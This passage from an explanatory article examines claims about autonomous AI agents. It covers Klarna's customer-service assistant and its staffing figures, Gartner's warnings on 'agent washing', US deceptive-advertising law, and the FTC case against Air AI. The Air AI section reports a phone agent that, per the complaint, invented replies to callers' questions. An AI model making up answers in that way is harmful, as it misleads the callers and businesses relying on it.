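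The assistant was therefore handling two-thirds of the chats but replacing only 23% of the agents (700 of 3,000). Many of its chats were simple questions, such as whether a customer had paid. The human agents may also have done other work, such as answering the phone. A company that used the AI's share of chats to estimate how many agents it could cut would have greatly overestimated the number.

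It is also unclear how Klarna converts chats into a number of employees. According to CX Dive, a trade publication, the assistant handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, or about 3,300 for each of the 700 agents. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said it handled 1.3 million "errands" a month, which he equated to the work of about 800 people, or roughly 1,600 each. An errand may be a bigger unit than a chat, or the conversion may have changed. Either way, the rise from 700 to 800 does not directly measure how much the assistant's work grew.

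That same month, Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Klarna promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. It started a trial with students, professionals and entrepreneurs working remotely on flexible hours, and hoped they would eventually replace its thousands of outsourced workers.

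Many news reports treated this as a retreat from AI. Siemiatkowski disagreed, and told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the assistant was getting more work. For example, it could now explain to customers why Klarna had refused them a service. The assistant's share of chats was still two-thirds, the same as at launch, which supports him on this point. Klarna had changed its mind about the remaining third, where it had been too keen to save money.

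Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. This is less impressive if the assistant gets the easy questions. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't handle more complicated problems.

By November 2025 Klarna was claiming that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. CX Dive (2025) noted that customer service and operations had cost $50 million in the latest quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. The number of active users had grown by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth, from roughly 49 cents to 44. The higher total therefore doesn't refute the claimed saving, but it covers more than customer service, so the assistant's contribution to the lower cost per user is unknown.

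In February 2026 Siemiatkowski described human service as a future "VIP experience" and said Klarna was recruiting agents from among its own customers. He also said nobody had lost a job when the assistant launched, because the outsourced agents moved to other work. CX Dive, which reported the remark, had earlier described Klarna as laying off workers. Klarna isn't the best source on what happened to the agents, because other companies employed them.

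*Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) also reported that Klarna's own workforce had shrunk from 7,000 to 3,000 by then, and that Siemiatkowski expected it to fall below 2,000 by 2030. The customer-service assistant can't directly explain much of this fall, because the agents it replaced were never on Klarna's payroll. Some of the reduction probably had nothing to do with AI either. Klarna cut about 800 jobs in 2022, and Siemiatkowski told CBS News that this was because investors' mood had changed. Klarna's headcount is therefore poor evidence for how many people another company could replace with an AI customer-service agent.

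### Agent washing

Agent washing means selling ordinary software, or people's work, as an autonomous AI agent. The research and advisory firm Gartner uses the term more narrowly, for vendors that relabel conventional automation, chatbots and AI assistants as agents. In June 2025, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling AI agents were "real", according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2025). Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear benefits.

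These estimates are much less exact than they look. 130 vendors would be 6.5% of a total of 2,000 but only 1.3% of 10,000. The figure of 130 also depends on how strictly Gartner defines an agent. Both estimates are well over a year old, and many products that were only chatbots in mid-2025 may have become agents since.

Companies use planning software to decide, for instance, how much stock to order and when. Gartner (2026) said in May that fully autonomous planning software would have to generate plans, choose the best one and carry it out without human intervention. It said most products fell short, and most of their "agentic" features interpreted questions, made recommendations or chatted with the user. It added that vendors claiming complete autonomy before 2027 were exaggerating. A buyer could test such a claim by asking the vendor to show all three steps on the buyer's own data.

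Gartner sells advice to both buyers and vendors of AI agents. It warns buyers not to mistake marketing for autonomy. *Ditch the Full Autonomy Fantasy Before It Kills Your AI Agent Renewals* (2026), a Gartner abstract published in March, warns technology chief executives that customers are comparing the human oversight the vendors' agents need with the job cuts those customers expected. The full research, which is for clients, offers the executives metrics that "redefine ROI in your favor" (return on investment). Gartner also states that its publications are opinions and not statements of fact. None of this makes its warnings wrong. They give buyers a reason to ask vendors hard questions, but they are not evidence about any particular product.

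Agent washing is a separate problem from hidden labour. A simple script that resets passwords may need no human help, so a vendor who calls it an AI agent misleads buyers about the technology but not about the staffing. Presto and Nate presented work done by people as automated.

### When a claim breaks US law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US law on deceptive advertising, Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under a 1983 FTC policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller intended to deceive. Sellers also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

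Suppose a seller advertises that its agent "handles 80% of refunds by itself", but contractors complete half of those refunds. A reasonable shop owner would take the claim to mean that software does the work. The claim would also affect whether the owner buys the agent, since hidden contractors bring their own costs and risks. A sentence about "human assistance" deep in the help pages probably wouldn't protect the seller, since the FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement gives.

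No general US rule appears to require a company to disclose that people help its AI product. Existing disclosure rules mostly require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, as California's bot law and the EU's AI Act do in certain situations. A seller who makes no claim about autonomy therefore often doesn't have to mention the people involved.

Silence about human labour can still be deceptive if it makes another claim misleading. Companies that raise money from investors have further duties, which is why the SEC could act against Presto. European data-protection law also requires companies to tell people what kinds of recipients will get their personal data, so a privacy notice may reveal that outside contractors see it, but not how much of the work they do.

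### The FTC's case against Air AI

Air AI, a company in Arizona, sold business coaching and software that was supposed to make and answer phone calls. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), filed that August, alleges that the company and its owners took roughly $19 million from customers, many of them small businesses, through false promises. An "access card" to the coaching and software cost $15,000 to $30,000, and a licence to use and resell the phone agent cost up to $100,000.

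Air AI made all three kinds of autonomy claim in its advertising. It said its agent could do "the entire job of a full time agent", required "zero management" and would replace existing or future sales staff. In a marketing video, the company compared the agent with a human sales representative who takes holidays, burns out and needs training.

The FTC alleges that some customers never received the phone agent. For others, it often failed at basic jobs such as placing calls, booking appointments and taking down email addresses. To get it to work at all, customers had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask. Customers were doing the hidden human work themselves, although Air AI had promised that there wouldn't be any.

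One licence holder spent months building an agent for a construction company. It only had to answer questions about a few floor plans and arrange follow-up meetings. According to the complaint, it read out parts of the script that callers weren't supposed to hear, hung up moments after people answered, and invented replies to questions the script didn't cover. The licence holder gave up on showing it to the construction company.

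The FTC announced a settlement with Air AI and its operators on 24 March 2026, according to National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The FTC says the proposed order bans them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any product. The order includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it because the defendants couldn't pay, leaving them to pay $50,000, half the price of one of the most expensive licences.

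*FTC Files New “AI Washing” Case*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, counts this as the FTC's third case under the Trump administration about unfounded claims for AI products. Another firm, DLA Piper (2025), concluded that claims about agents and productivity were now coming under scrutiny and advised companies to review theirs. That seems sensible, but the case offers limited guidance to a more careful seller, because much of it concerned false promises about earnings and refunds, and the product allegedly barely worked. It doesn't settle how much supervision an agent can need before "zero management" becomes deceptive.

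### Is "autonomous" a matter of degree?

Sellers can reply that buyers don't take "autonomous" literally. People already talk about levels of autonomy in cars, and hardly anyone expects a business system to run forever without attention. Official definitions are also loose. Wilson and colleagues quote a 2023 UK government paper that defines autonomous systems as able to make decisions without "the express intent or ongoing control of a human". An agent whose work somebody checks the next morning could meet that definition. Many buyers are also companies that can run a trial, read the documentation and negotiate a contract, so they need less protection than consumers do.

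This defence works fairly well for the word "autonomous" on its own. US law also tolerates vague boasts that no reasonable customer would rely on. Passi and Singh concede that agents would lose much of their practical value if users had to review every action, so a seller can fairly advertise that customers will have less to do.

The defence is much weaker for claims like "zero management" or "without a human agent", which aren't matters of degree, and for percentages, which customers will reasonably take as measurements. A small business also can't easily find out how much help an agent needs if it has to buy a $25,000 licence before it can run a realistic trial.

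Even buyers who understand that autonomy is a matter of degree need to know how autonomous a product is, and sellers often don't tell them. All seven robotaxi companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose how often people intervene. The seller of a refund agent could instead advertise that the agent resolves 65 of every 100 conversations and needs about two minutes of the shop's time for each one it handles. That advertisement would be less exciting, but it would help a shop decide how many people to keep.
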